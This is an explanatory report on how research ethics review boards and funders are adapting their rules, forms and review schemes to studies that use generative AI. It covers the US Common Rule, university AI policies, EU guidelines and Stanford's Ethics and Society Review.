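# How institutional review boards are adapting to generative AI, and what their methods offer the oversight of frontier AI

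## What a review board does and which studies it must see

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that decides whether a study on people may begin, and on what terms. Many countries call it a research ethics committee; "review board" covers both. Universities and hospitals run their own boards, and commercial boards review studies for a fee. They mostly review drug trials, psychology experiments, surveys, interviews and studies of medical records. In the past few years, researchers have also begun to send them studies that use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or speech on request. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and fifteen other federal departments and agencies published the last major revision of the American rules for research on people in January 2017, before generative AI was in general use.

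### The Belmont principles

Those rules rest on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in April 1979. Congress had created the commission in 1974 and told it to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The report, reproduced in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, cites Nazi doctors' experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men. The researchers withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, to avoid interrupting the study.

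The commission settled on three principles and tied each to a practical duty. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers must therefore obtain informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, so somebody has to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. Researchers may not pick subjects because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate.

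The commissioners also drew a line between research and practice. A doctor who treats a patient solely to help that patient is engaged in practice, even if the treatment is new and untested. Research aims at general knowledge. The commissioners wanted a board to review any activity that contained an element of research. In a footnote, they left policy on "social experimentation" to a successor body because they thought its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research.

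### Who sits on a board and what it can do

The Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A), which dates from 1991, turned the principles into regulation. It stayed almost unchanged until the 2017 revision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds. The current wording, in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires at least one member who works mainly in science, at least one who works mainly outside it, and at least one who has no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The rule does not require any particular technical speciality, so a board can lawfully review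 a study of chatbots even if no member knows how they work. The board may invite an expert to advise it, but the expert cannot vote.

A board can approve a study at a meeting only if a majority of its members are present, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present vote for it. The board can approve the study, require changes first, or refuse. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. The institution's officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has not.

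A board's authority continues after approval. Investigators must report any proposed change and wait for the board to review it before making it, unless waiting would leave subjects in immediate danger. They must also promptly report unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others". The board may send someone to watch the consent process or the research itself. It can suspend or end the study if investigators break the board's conditions or if unexpected serious harm to subjects comes to light.

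### The questions that decide the level of review

Most studies never reach a full board meeting. Whether a study does depends on a series of questions, several of which can rule out the need for one.

The first question is whether the activity is research at all. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The test is the activity's purpose, not its danger or novelty. A hospital is doing quality control if it checks whether its own appointment chatbot gives patients the right times, but it is doing research if it designs the check to learn whether such chatbots work in hospitals generally. The rule also explicitly excludes some activities, including journalism and oral history about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and intelligence and defence operations.

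The next question is whether the research has a human subject. A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information or biological samples through "intervention or interaction" with them and then uses that material. Intervention covers both physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes to the person's surroundings made for research purposes. Interaction covers communication between investigator and subject. A living person is also a human subject if an investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about them, even if the two never meet. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record.

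Whether research on personal data falls under the rule often depends on whether the data are "identifiable", meaning that the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator". Research on de-identified data, which have been stripped of names and other direct identifiers, therefore generally falls outside the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a genome sequence without its labels is not considered readily identifiable. But what an investigator can readily ascertain depends on the tools available, and some commentators argue that AI is making re-identification easier. The 2017 revision required the agencies to re-examine the definition within a year and at least every four years after that, and to assess which technologies can turn anonymous material back into identifiable information.

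A study with human subjects may still be exempt. The rule lists eight exempt categories, which HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* proposes to consider widening. Three of them matter most for studies that use AI:

- Surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behaviour are exempt if the investigator records the answers in a form that does not readily identify anyone, or if disclosure could not reasonably damage the subjects. Surveys and interviews of children do not qualify.
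- "Benign behavioral interventions" are exempt on similar terms if adults agree to them beforehand. They must be brief, harmless and painless, with no likely lasting ill effect; playing an online game is one of the rule's examples. A study that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they have agreed in advance to be unaware or misled.
- Secondary research, which reuses information somebody collected for another purpose, is exempt if the information is publicly available. It is also exempt if the investigator records it without identifiers, does not contact the people concerned and does not re-identify them. Health records already under federal medical privacy rules have an exemption of their own.

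The remaining categories cover ordinary teaching methods, studies of public benefit programmes, taste tests, and the storage and reuse of data under a general consent given in advance. Some exemptions still require a review. For instance, if investigators keep survey answers in identifiable form and disclosure could harm people, the study is exempt only after a "limited" review, in which a board member checks the protections for privacy and confidentiality.

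For all other studies, the level of risk helps determine the type of review. A study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of its possible harm or discomfort are no greater than "those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A minimal-risk study can go through expedited review if it is also a kind of study on a list published by HHS; the list on the HHS website dates from 1998. In expedited review, the chair or an experienced member decides alone and can do anything the full board can except reject the study.

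The full board reviews studies that pose more than minimal risk or are not on the list. It must review them again at least once a year, but this yearly review normally stops once only data analysis remains.

### What a board must find before it approves

Approval under HHS's text requires the board to satisfy itself on every one of these points:

- The study minimises risks to subjects, through sound design and, where possible, by relying on procedures they would undergo anyway.
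- The risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge expected.
- The selection of subjects is fair.
- Investigators will seek informed consent from each subject or a legal representative, and will document it, unless the rule allows otherwise.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the incoming data to keep subjects safe.
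- Where appropriate, it protects privacy and keeps data confidential.
- Extra safeguards are in place for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children and prisoners.

When weighing a study's risks against its benefits, a board should leave out the "possible long-range effects" of putting the new knowledge to use, because the rule places them outside the board's responsibility. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. This restriction matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a team wants to train a model to infer people's illnesses from recordings of their voices. The board has to consider what would happen to the volunteers if the recordings leaked, but it should not consider whether insurers might one day use the method on everyone else.

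Under this restriction, a board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but disregards harm that may follow from applying it. The Belmont Report took a wider view, at least in principle. It said that the risks and benefits of research may affect society at large, though it gave special weight to those affecting the research subject. The clause covers only the later application of knowledge, however, and does not bar all consideration of outsiders. The duty to report risks to "others" shows that the drafters had people besides the subjects in mind, at least once a study is running.

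### Consent, and when a board can waive it

Investigators must obtain consent before they involve anyone in a study. They must first summarize the key information in language the person understands, then give whatever else a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. They must also allow time for discussion, and they may not use a consent form in which people give up their legal rights.

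To obtain informed consent, investigators explain that the study is research, what it is for, how long it lasts and what will happen, including anything experimental. They describe the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits, any alternative treatment, and how far they will keep records confidential. If the risk is more than minimal, they explain whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries. They name someone to contact and say that taking part is voluntary and that anyone may leave without penalty. If they collect identifiable information or samples, they must also state whether they or others might remove the identifiers and reuse the material in later studies without asking again. Beyond these basic elements, some apply only where relevant, such as a warning that a procedure may carry risks nobody can yet foresee.

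A board can waive consent, or leave out or alter some of its elements, if it finds and documents that the study meets all of the following conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk. It must be impracticable to carry out without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable information, without the identifiers. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Investigators must give subjects the relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. Inconvenience to the researcher is not enough to justify a waiver. A separate waiver covers studies of public benefit programmes that state or local officials run or approve.

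The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices under its own research rules, gave boards a similar power in December 2023 with its *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023). The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024) describes this change as one of several steps toward aligning the two sets of rules, as Congress instructed in 2016. That work is unfinished. The Common Rule already requires a single board for most federally funded, nonexempt studies that span several American institutions, but the FDA's version of that requirement was still a proposal in July 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026).

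### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule covers only research on people that a participating US federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise brings under the rule. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *The FDA Continues to Work on Harmonization With the Revised Common Rule* explains that FDA's regulations cover studies of the products the agency regulates, including studies paid for by industry. A federally funded trial of a new drug may have to comply with both sets of rules.

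An institution that takes federal money for such research gives the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules. Under HHS guidance, American institutions can choose to extend this commitment to all their research, whoever pays for it. That option may change, because HHS revised the assurance form in March 2026 and is still revising the guidance.

Most product testing by companies falls outside the regulations. WCG, a commercial review board, tells a biotechnology company in *Questions on regulations for process development and purchased human cells* that the regulations do not apply to privately funded work outside FDA's remit unless the organisation has chosen to apply them. A technology firm that tests which of two chatbot versions its customers prefer is usually in that position, because it spends its own money and the chatbot is neither a drug nor a medical device. Many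 such tests might not count as research anyway, since the firm wants to improve a product rather than produce general knowledge.

The best-known case is an experiment on emotional contagion that Facebook ran on its users' news feeds. After the results appeared in PNAS and caused an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that its policy was to adhere to the Common Rule but that Facebook, as a private company, had not been obliged to follow it. He was still concerned that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. A journal can refuse to publish a study, but only after the experiment has been run.

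### Other countries

Outside the United States, the duty to seek review often depends less on who pays for the research. In the European Union, an ethics committee must review every clinical trial of a medicine, including those that companies fund, while national law and university policy govern most interviews and surveys. European data protection law also applies to both companies and universities. Its test of whether data are identifiable is broader than the American one because it considers the means that anyone, not only the investigator, is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Canada ties its national policy to federal research funding, but an institution that accepts the money must apply the policy to all its research on people. Australia lets many early drug trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. Ropes & Gray reports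 that HHS now cites this system as a faster model. China requires ethics review of some AI development itself. HHS applies the Common Rule's requirements to the foreign research it supports, unless it has found the local protections equivalent.

### Three uses of generative AI in research

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems that matter most to boards. Developers train them on large amounts of text so that they can produce and analyse language. Researchers use LLMs at three points in a study, and a different part of the rules applies to each use.

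Researchers probably use generative AI most often for analysis. A team that has interviewed sixty nurses might ask a model to sort the transcripts into themes, or a hospital might use one to analyze years of clinical notes. The board has to decide whether the material is identifiable and whether an exemption applies. It also has to know where the text goes, since many models run on an outside company's servers. Investigators may also use identifiable records to build new AI tools, and the Congressional Research Service lists the adequacy of the Common Rule's protections for that work as an open issue for policymakers.

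In other studies the model deals with participants directly. It may interview them, tutor them, act as a counsellor, or join an online discussion in which people take it for a human. The Common Rule describes interaction as contact between investigator and subject, which fits a chatbot awkwardly, but such a study will often count as an intervention in the person's surroundings. A harder, practical problem is that a board cannot read in advance everything a language model will tell a participant, as it can with the questions in a questionnaire.

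Researchers can also use a model in the consent process to draft the form, put it into plainer words, or answer questions from people deciding whether to join. The Common Rule makes the investigator responsible for obtaining consent and guarantees an opportunity to discuss the information, but it does not require the discussion to be with a person.

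## The case for keeping the existing rules and adding AI guidance

Most institutions have responded to generative AI by keeping the existing rules for research review and adding guidance and forms. Defenders of this approach think informed consent and a reasonable balance of risk and benefit matter just as much when a chatbot conducts an interview as when a graduate student does. Boards already have the power to insist on both, and mainly need better questions to ask researchers.

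The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth version, state this view plainly: "AI does not change the principles of responsible research." The Commission describes its recommendations as a translation of current expectations rather than new requirements. Northeastern University in Boston took the same position when it began piloting an AI form for its review board. According to the university's *New Form* (2025), the form "does not change any expectations related to review". It is meant to give the board the right information at the start.

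Institutions can also rewrite guidance quickly. The Commission published one version of its guidelines in May 2026 and the next in October, whereas the Common Rule stayed almost unchanged from 1991 to 2017. The rule's general wording covers much that its drafters did not foresee. For example, it requires researchers to get approval before changing a study, and a board can apply that requirement when a team wants to switch to a newer language model partway through.

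*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also argues that boards should work from the Belmont Report, the research regulations and international standards for medical software, because these survive a change of government. The paper contrasts them with extra AI questions piloted in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' review system, which drew mainly on a 2020 executive order. Federal AI policy has shifted with each administration since, so asking investigators to affirm principles based on it "becomes a moving target".

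### The three-stage framework

Eto and colleagues at TechInHSR, North Star Review Board and the Mayo Clinic have built one of the more detailed versions of this approach, in which the intensity of review depends on how close an AI system is to affecting people. They took the idea from medical device guidance, which separates gathering evidence about software from trying it on patients, and extended it to education and social research.

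Before development starts, the researchers write a statement of what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions people may and may not base on its output. One example is a model that predicts which undergraduates are likely to struggle. Academic advisers would use it in large introductory courses at a public university. They could contact a student to offer support, which the student could decline. Nobody could enter the score in the student's official record or use it in a grade appeal or a disciplinary case.

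In Stage 1, discovery, the team trains the model on existing records, such as past students' grades and course software logs, and nobody acts on the results. The board examines whether the data are accurate, whether they represent the people the tool is meant for, and whether the use raises problems of consent. It also reviews the scientific design, since Eto and colleagues consider privacy protection insufficient on its own at this stage. The board should check the team's claims as well, because the researchers may not write as if the model has helped an adviser when it has only found patterns in old records. They can describe wider ambitions as future aims, but the board must approve a modification before they move to the next stage.

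Stage 2 is validation. Advisers now see risk scores for past or invented students and rate whether the scores make sense. The scores must not affect how any real student is treated, and the board's approval letter should list the controls that ensure this. The board checks how the researchers plan to measure accuracy, compare performance across demographic groups, and test the system with ambiguous or hostile inputs. In clinical research, it also determines whether the software is a medical device. In other fields, it asks whether the system "meaningfully influences decisions" about people's rights, opportunities or access to services. If it does, the study belongs in Stage 3.

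Stage 3 is deployment in real settings, still as research. Advisers contact actual students because of their scores. The board has to make sure that four safeguards are in place:

- Participants and professionals can contest or override the AI's output without penalty.
- Participants know that AI is involved in decisions about them. If the design depends on hiding this, the researchers must debrief them afterwards.
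- A monitoring plan names the measures the team will track, how often, who will review them, and what results would lead the team to change or stop the study.
- A decommissioning plan explains how the team will switch the system off when the study ends, pauses or stops early.

If the institution then adopts the tool for everyday use, the board's role ends and the institution's other governance bodies take over. Projects can move back a stage when a team retrains or changes its model.

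The framework suits a tool that researchers build themselves for one purpose, but it fits a commercial language model less well. The company trained the model before the study began, so the researchers may have little to tell the board about the training data. They can still describe how they will use the model. However, Eto and colleagues want the opening statement to cover a "specific function, not general capability", and a general-purpose chatbot can do many things that the statement doesn't list.

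Much discovery work uses public or de-identified data, which often puts it in an exempt category or outside the Common Rule. A board that wants to examine every Stage 1 project therefore has to rely on its institution's own policy, because the federal rule does not require researchers to submit all of them.

Eto and colleagues presented the framework at more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025. They took audiences through invented cases and simplified the framework in response to feedback. They report that at least 21 institutions have formally adopted or adapted it, but the figure is based on feedback and they do not list the institutions. They do name the University of Washington, which has written a detailed rubric for applying the Belmont principles to AI. Their evidence of benefit is grateful messages from attendees and reports that reviewers felt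 more confident.

That evidence is weak. Eto and colleagues published a policy brief that does not compare boards that use the framework with boards that do not. They criticise the Veterans Affairs pilot for measuring reviewers' attitudes, such as how easy they found the assessment, without showing that the questions changed any decision or protected participants better. The same criticism applies to their own figures. Twenty-one adoptions are good evidence that boards wanted a structure like this, but they do not show whether it catches problems that an ordinary review would miss.

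The Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard offers boards that review clinical trials a framework that also works within the existing rules.

### What four universities require

Most researchers encounter this approach through a form or a web page. Northeastern has a pilot form. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)*, updated in May 2025, is much longer and includes worked examples. San Diego State University sets out its requirements in *Using AI in Human Subjects Research*, and the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse has a short *IRB Tipsheet*, dated August 2025.

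| University | When it applies | What researchers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | Any study on people that involves an AI system, exempt or not, and any existing study that adds one | Submit the form with the application; explain risks such as bias and false output, and how participants will learn about the AI |
| NC State University | AI interacts with participants, serves as an intervention, alters their environment, analyses identifiable data about them, or generates information about an individual | Describe the tool, its training if possible, its limits and its planned interactions; plan for monitoring bias and unexpected problems; pass a separate security review |
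| SDSU | Any study before the board that involves AI | Supply six items: the technology, its purpose, a data plan, a statement on bias, consent wording and a monitoring plan |
| UW-La Crosse | Generative AI handles identifiable data, collects data from people, or stands in for the researcher | Limit the tool's access to sensitive data; tell participants what it will receive and what will happen to it |

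The biggest difference is what triggers the requirements. At Northeastern and San Diego State, any use of AI does, so a sociologist who runs interview recordings through transcription software has to report it, even if the study is otherwise routine. NC State looks at what the AI does to participants or what information it obtains about them, which stays close to the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. In its examples, a researcher training a model to teach weightlifting needs no approval to use unrestricted, publicly available videos, but does need it to invite people in and film them lifting. A researcher also needs approval to use coursework from their own students, but not to use sample assignments from a public website.

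A broad trigger brings in many trivial cases, but researchers do not have to decide for themselves whether their use of AI matters. NC State's narrower test spares them some paperwork and relies more on their judgement, for instance about whether an AI tool could re-identify someone from a combination of details.

The universities also differ on what data researchers may give AI tools. San Diego State tells researchers to use only platforms it has licensed, and not to upload health information or student records to any AI platform. NC State generally bars the use of generative tools on identifiable data in its sensitive "red" and "purple" classes, but it allows its licensed version of Zoom to transcribe recordings up to the "red" level. La Crosse offers sample consent wording for a study that enters de-identified survey answers into ChatGPT. The wording warns participants that the tool may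 learn from their answers and that individual answers cannot be removed afterward. A project approved on one campus might therefore need to be redesigned for another.

Some of the demands go beyond disclosure. For studies of health outcomes, NC State wants researchers to run an established treatment or method alongside the AI so they can check its output. San Diego State applies "enhanced review" to studies that use AI in high-stakes decisions about participants without meaningful human oversight, and it may refuse them. Other demands are hard to meet. NC State asks how the AI was trained and on what data, but adds "if possible", and it lets researchers tell participants that the answer is unknown, as it often will be with a commercial model.

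Local guidance can also go out of date unnoticed. San Diego State bars researchers from using public tools such as Bard for sensitive data without special safeguards, and lists Gemini, which has been Google's name for Bard since 2024, among its licensed platforms. La Crosse at least asks readers to report anything outdated.

### What the European Commission asks

The Commission's guidelines come from the European Research Area Forum, where governments, the Commission and research bodies discuss policy. They are not binding, and existing law takes precedence over them. The fourth version is based on four points. Researchers should always consider whether AI is the right tool for the task. They and their institutions remain accountable for the work. Confidentiality is "non-negotiable". People need to disclose their use of AI for others to trust the results.

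In the May 2026 version of its guidance, the European Commission says researchers should report any AI use that substantially shaped their work and allow for the fact that the same input can produce different output. They should keep unpublished or sensitive material out of external AI systems unless they have assurances that nobody will reuse it. They need consent or another lawful basis before giving such a system other people's personal data. They should avoid relying on generative AI to judge colleagues' papers or funding proposals.

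Research organisations should train staff at every career level, track how people use AI, and make it safe for them to admit using it. Where possible, they should run AI tools they govern themselves, on their own machines or in the cloud. In the most common case review boards see, a team with sixty interview transcripts could then analyse them without giving the text to an outside company that might keep it.

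The October version adds guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) and expands the guidance on peer review and the evaluation of proposals, according to the European Commission's October 16 announcement. It is still addressed to researchers, research organisations and funders, with no separate recommendations for ethics committees. A committee member can learn from it how a careful researcher should behave, but it doesn't list the questions to settle before approving a study. In Europe, national law, data protection law and the committees themselves determine those questions.

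### Why American boards write their own rules

American boards have no equivalent document that the government keeps up to date. The closest was *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts that had advised HHS since 2003. In it, the panel answered a list of questions about AI. Its members could not at first agree on a short description of the technology, according to the July version, which HHS keeps online. They had agreed on one by October 19, when they approved the document.

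Universities still rely on this advice. NC State lists the October version under federal guidance, and La Crosse cites the July one. Yet the committee doubted that the existing rules were good enough, concluding that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

The committee reached this conclusion by following an AI study through the regulations. Much of the research uses data collected for another purpose, such as medical records or social media posts, so it is likely to be exempt. If a study is not exempt, the board will probably classify it as minimal risk, send it to expedited review and waive consent. The board will still check privacy and fair selection, but SACHRP thought most boards would feel unable to weigh harm to whole groups, such as profiling, because of the clause directing them to disregard the long-range effects of new knowledge.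 Even when every step follows the rules, the people in the data may have little protection and no say.

The committee did clarify some points of interpretation for boards. SACHRP accepted that collecting data only to train or test an algorithm is not research, because it does not aim at general knowledge, provided the algorithm will be applied only to the original dataset. It compared developing an algorithm for use on other people to developing a diagnostic test, and wanted the same degree of oversight. It also rejected the idea that boards should ask whether a photograph scraped from the web is "about" the person in it, since this would complicate reviews for no good reason.

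Its main requests, however, went to the Secretary of HHS. It said that the re-examination of identifiability required by the Common Rule was "overdue", and asked for a clearer definition of public and private information. It suspected that researchers could use AI to reconstruct sensitive facts about people from supposedly anonymous data, and thereby study "virtual subjects" without following the rules for real ones. It also warned that leaving group harms and privacy to individual institutions could create a "patchwork of inconsistent protections". The four university policies partly support this warning, at least in how they treat data.

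SACHRP approved its advice six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The advice covered machine learning on large datasets but did not address chatbots that counsel participants or answer their questions about consent. Mondaq's *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* reports that a committee meeting planned for March 19, 2025 did not take place. The committee's termination took effect on March 31, and HHS's website still carried the termination notice in October 2026. The committee's last charter would have expired by then anyway, since HHS's *Charter Renewal of the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protection* (2024) had extended it to October 1, 2026. An unofficial successor committee has no formal role in advising the department.

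In the same months, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees boards, shrank to about 10 staff, compared with roughly 40 at full strength, according to Robert Steinbrook's *Outrage of the Month* (2025). Its director, who had started only in October 2024, lost the job in the cuts. Steinbrook writes for Public Citizen, a campaigning group that opposes the cuts, and his figures are for spring 2025. He also concedes that the office had never had the resources to inspect many boards or issue much formal guidance. The cuts worsened that shortage just as universities were drafting their AI policies.

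HHS is still working on the rules, but its proposal to consider widening the exempt categories departs from SACHRP's advice. The committee worried that exemptions written before AI was common already covered too much.

### Whether boards can judge the answers

Better questions help only if someone on the board can tell a good answer from a bad one. There is little direct evidence on whether boards can do this. Some of it comes from Tanzania, where Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 15 members of health research ethics committees and the heads of 10 committee secretariats between October 2023 and June 2024. The members included five doctors, three lawyers and one information technologist.

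Most of the secretariat heads' complaints about AI studies concerned skills and systems. Their written procedures did not mention AI, so staff had to interpret general procedures, which slowed reviews. A good form could fix this, but other problems are harder to fix. One head said that staff could "ensure that forms are complete" but that assessing an algorithm's fairness or bias was "beyond our current capacity". Another called monitoring AI research after approval "nearly impossible with current resources". Committees often turned to outside specialists, but finding and coordinating them created more work and sometimes a backlog.

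The three-stage framework gives boards those same tasks. In Stage 2 they assess statistical performance and bias, and in Stage 3 they make sure that somebody is monitoring the system. A committee that can do neither may still collect a full set of documents, making its approval look more careful than it was.

The study is small, and the researchers chose participants for their experience or, where access was difficult, their availability. Tanzania's committees also have problems that a well-funded American board may not share. Fewer than ten of the 17 registered committees consistently work at full capacity, and members described a shortage of money and reviewers for studies of every kind. The interviews also predate most of the guidance described here. Still, Haule and colleagues found that general experience was not the main limitation. Half of the secretariat staff had more than five years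 of it. They lacked technical knowledge of AI, which long service on a board does not provide in any country.

There are signs of the same need in the United States. When Eto and colleagues presented their framework at American institutions, requests for AI training were a common theme in the feedback. The Common Rule already allows a board to call in an expert, so a lack of money is a more likely obstacle than the existing rules. Haule and colleagues recommend steady funding, along with training, technical advisers and better digital systems, all of which cost far more than a new form. Steinbrook points out that American boards face a loss of support as the government cancels research grants and cuts the overhead payments that come with them.

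## The case for reviewing harm to people outside the study

A board with ample money and technical advice could still approve an AI project that later does serious harm, because the people harmed may not be in the study. Elisa Hurley, then executive director of PRIM&R, an association whose members oversee research ethics, made this argument in its 2022 piece *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. Hurley thinks AI research usually poses little risk to the people whose data train a model. She sees a more serious risk to the people on whom the model is later used.

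Her main example is a risk score that hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it was biased against Black patients. Its designers had treated spending on health care as a measure of need. Black patients spent less because they had less money and less access to care. The score therefore rated them as needing less, and they could miss out on extra care even if they were not in the original dataset.

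### How a harmful project passes both rules

Suppose a university team wants to build a similar score from a hospital's old records. The Common Rule protects living individuals "about whom" an investigator obtains information. If the hospital removes the names first, the project generally has no human subjects and needs no review.

Some boards would let the study through even with the names left in. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that boards like the one at Stanford, their own university, do not consider a study to involve human subjects if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. That reading is open to dispute. In its July 2022 advice on the HHS website, SACHRP thought that people whose identifiable private information goes into AI research should count as human subjects.

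If the board follows SACHRP, it reviews the project, probably as a minimal-risk study that needs no consent. A member who notices the spending measure may object that sick Black patients will get low scores. But the harm would fall on future patients and come from applying the team's findings, so the board should leave it out under the clause on long-range effects. The hoped-for improvement in care still counts in the project's favour. The board approves the study without anyone breaking a rule. It would see the score again only if the team later tested it on current patients as research.

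SACHRP found the same imbalance in consent forms, which must describe benefits "to the subject or to others" but only risks to the subject. A reader who commented on PRIM&R's *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research*, the second part of Hurley's article, argued that a board can get around the clause by treating the importance of the knowledge as negative if the foreseeable result of a study is that people lose benefits or go to prison. The argument is ingenious, but a board that relied on it would be considering much of what the clause excludes.

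### Changing the boards or going around them

In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2025), Carolyn Chapman and colleagues want to reconsider the Common Rule, especially its provisions on how boards weigh risks, what researchers disclose when they seek consent, and when boards may waive consent. The article drew 15 commentaries. In their reply, *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), Chapman and colleagues wrote that they had mainly wanted to start a discussion.

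Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), who run Stanford's alternative, wrote *Looking Beyond the IRB*, an editorial for the same journal issue. They agree that researchers must prevent harm to groups, but they do not want review boards to take on the job. They also doubt that consent can help, because someone who refuses to join a study is still exposed to whatever the results imply about their group, as long as other members take part. They would rather make researchers answer for the consequences, starting with their funding applications. In a related request, SACHRP had asked HHS to consider harm to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund.

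### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalls in Stanford University's *Q&A* that the Stanford scheme grew out of an email about a rejected grant. In that email, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that boards look at risks to human subjects but not to human society. Most AI research at Stanford never went before the review board, but researchers often sought grants. In 2020, Bernstein, Satz and two colleagues persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) to withhold its grants until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

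Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page for a small grant, describing their project's risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The founders began asking for principles after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

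HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to a faculty panel, whose members have come from departments as varied as anthropology and management science. At least two members read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from outside it. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but the researchers see only the comments. The panel discusses the most worrying cases. It clears some proposals and asks the teams behind others to reply in writing, more than once if necessary. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* says the exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the decision.

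In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues also counted which risks came up in the 35 seed proposals:

| Risk | Named by researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data or participants do not represent the people affected | 18 | 6 |
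| Matters for the ordinary review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people have no part in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Others could turn the technology to harmful ends | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society at large | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

For 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel raised at least one risk that the researchers had missed, but it suggested specific remedies for only six.

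Researchers promised remedies of varying strength. One team planned to build AI tutors, and the panel worried that a system trained to keep students engaged would concentrate on those who were easiest to engage. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity. Another team wanted to build a device that senses stress in people at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The team at first addressed only how it would protect its own data. After further discussion, it promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. The panel accepted this, although an employer could still have the device built without those features.

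Researchers mostly liked the process. In a survey answered by people from 23 of the 35 seed projects, all said they would go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 37% and 77%. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could point to a concrete change. One of the four was thinking of making privacy the main subject of the research. Another researcher said the final round felt "a little bit like busy work". These accounts are self-reported, and a few researchers had applied to HAI partly because it had an ethics review.

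Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of research, that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team was building a model to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use the model to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards than the team first offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began work on a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

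The scheme is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals that closed in August 2026, requires the one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. It is less clear how far the scheme has spread, but Stanford University (2023) reported that other programmes on campus were exploring it and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford founders drew on Microsoft Research's own broad ethics review, which dates from 2013. Waeiss and colleagues write that the European Research Council runs a similar process and, in complex cases, makes the researchers' promises part of the grant contract.

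### Whether reviewers can foresee harm

In 2024, NSF asked for advice on making ethical and social risks part of its grant reviews. COGR, an association of research universities, was wary. Its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) calls it an "impossible task" to predict what an unknown wrongdoer might do with basic research.

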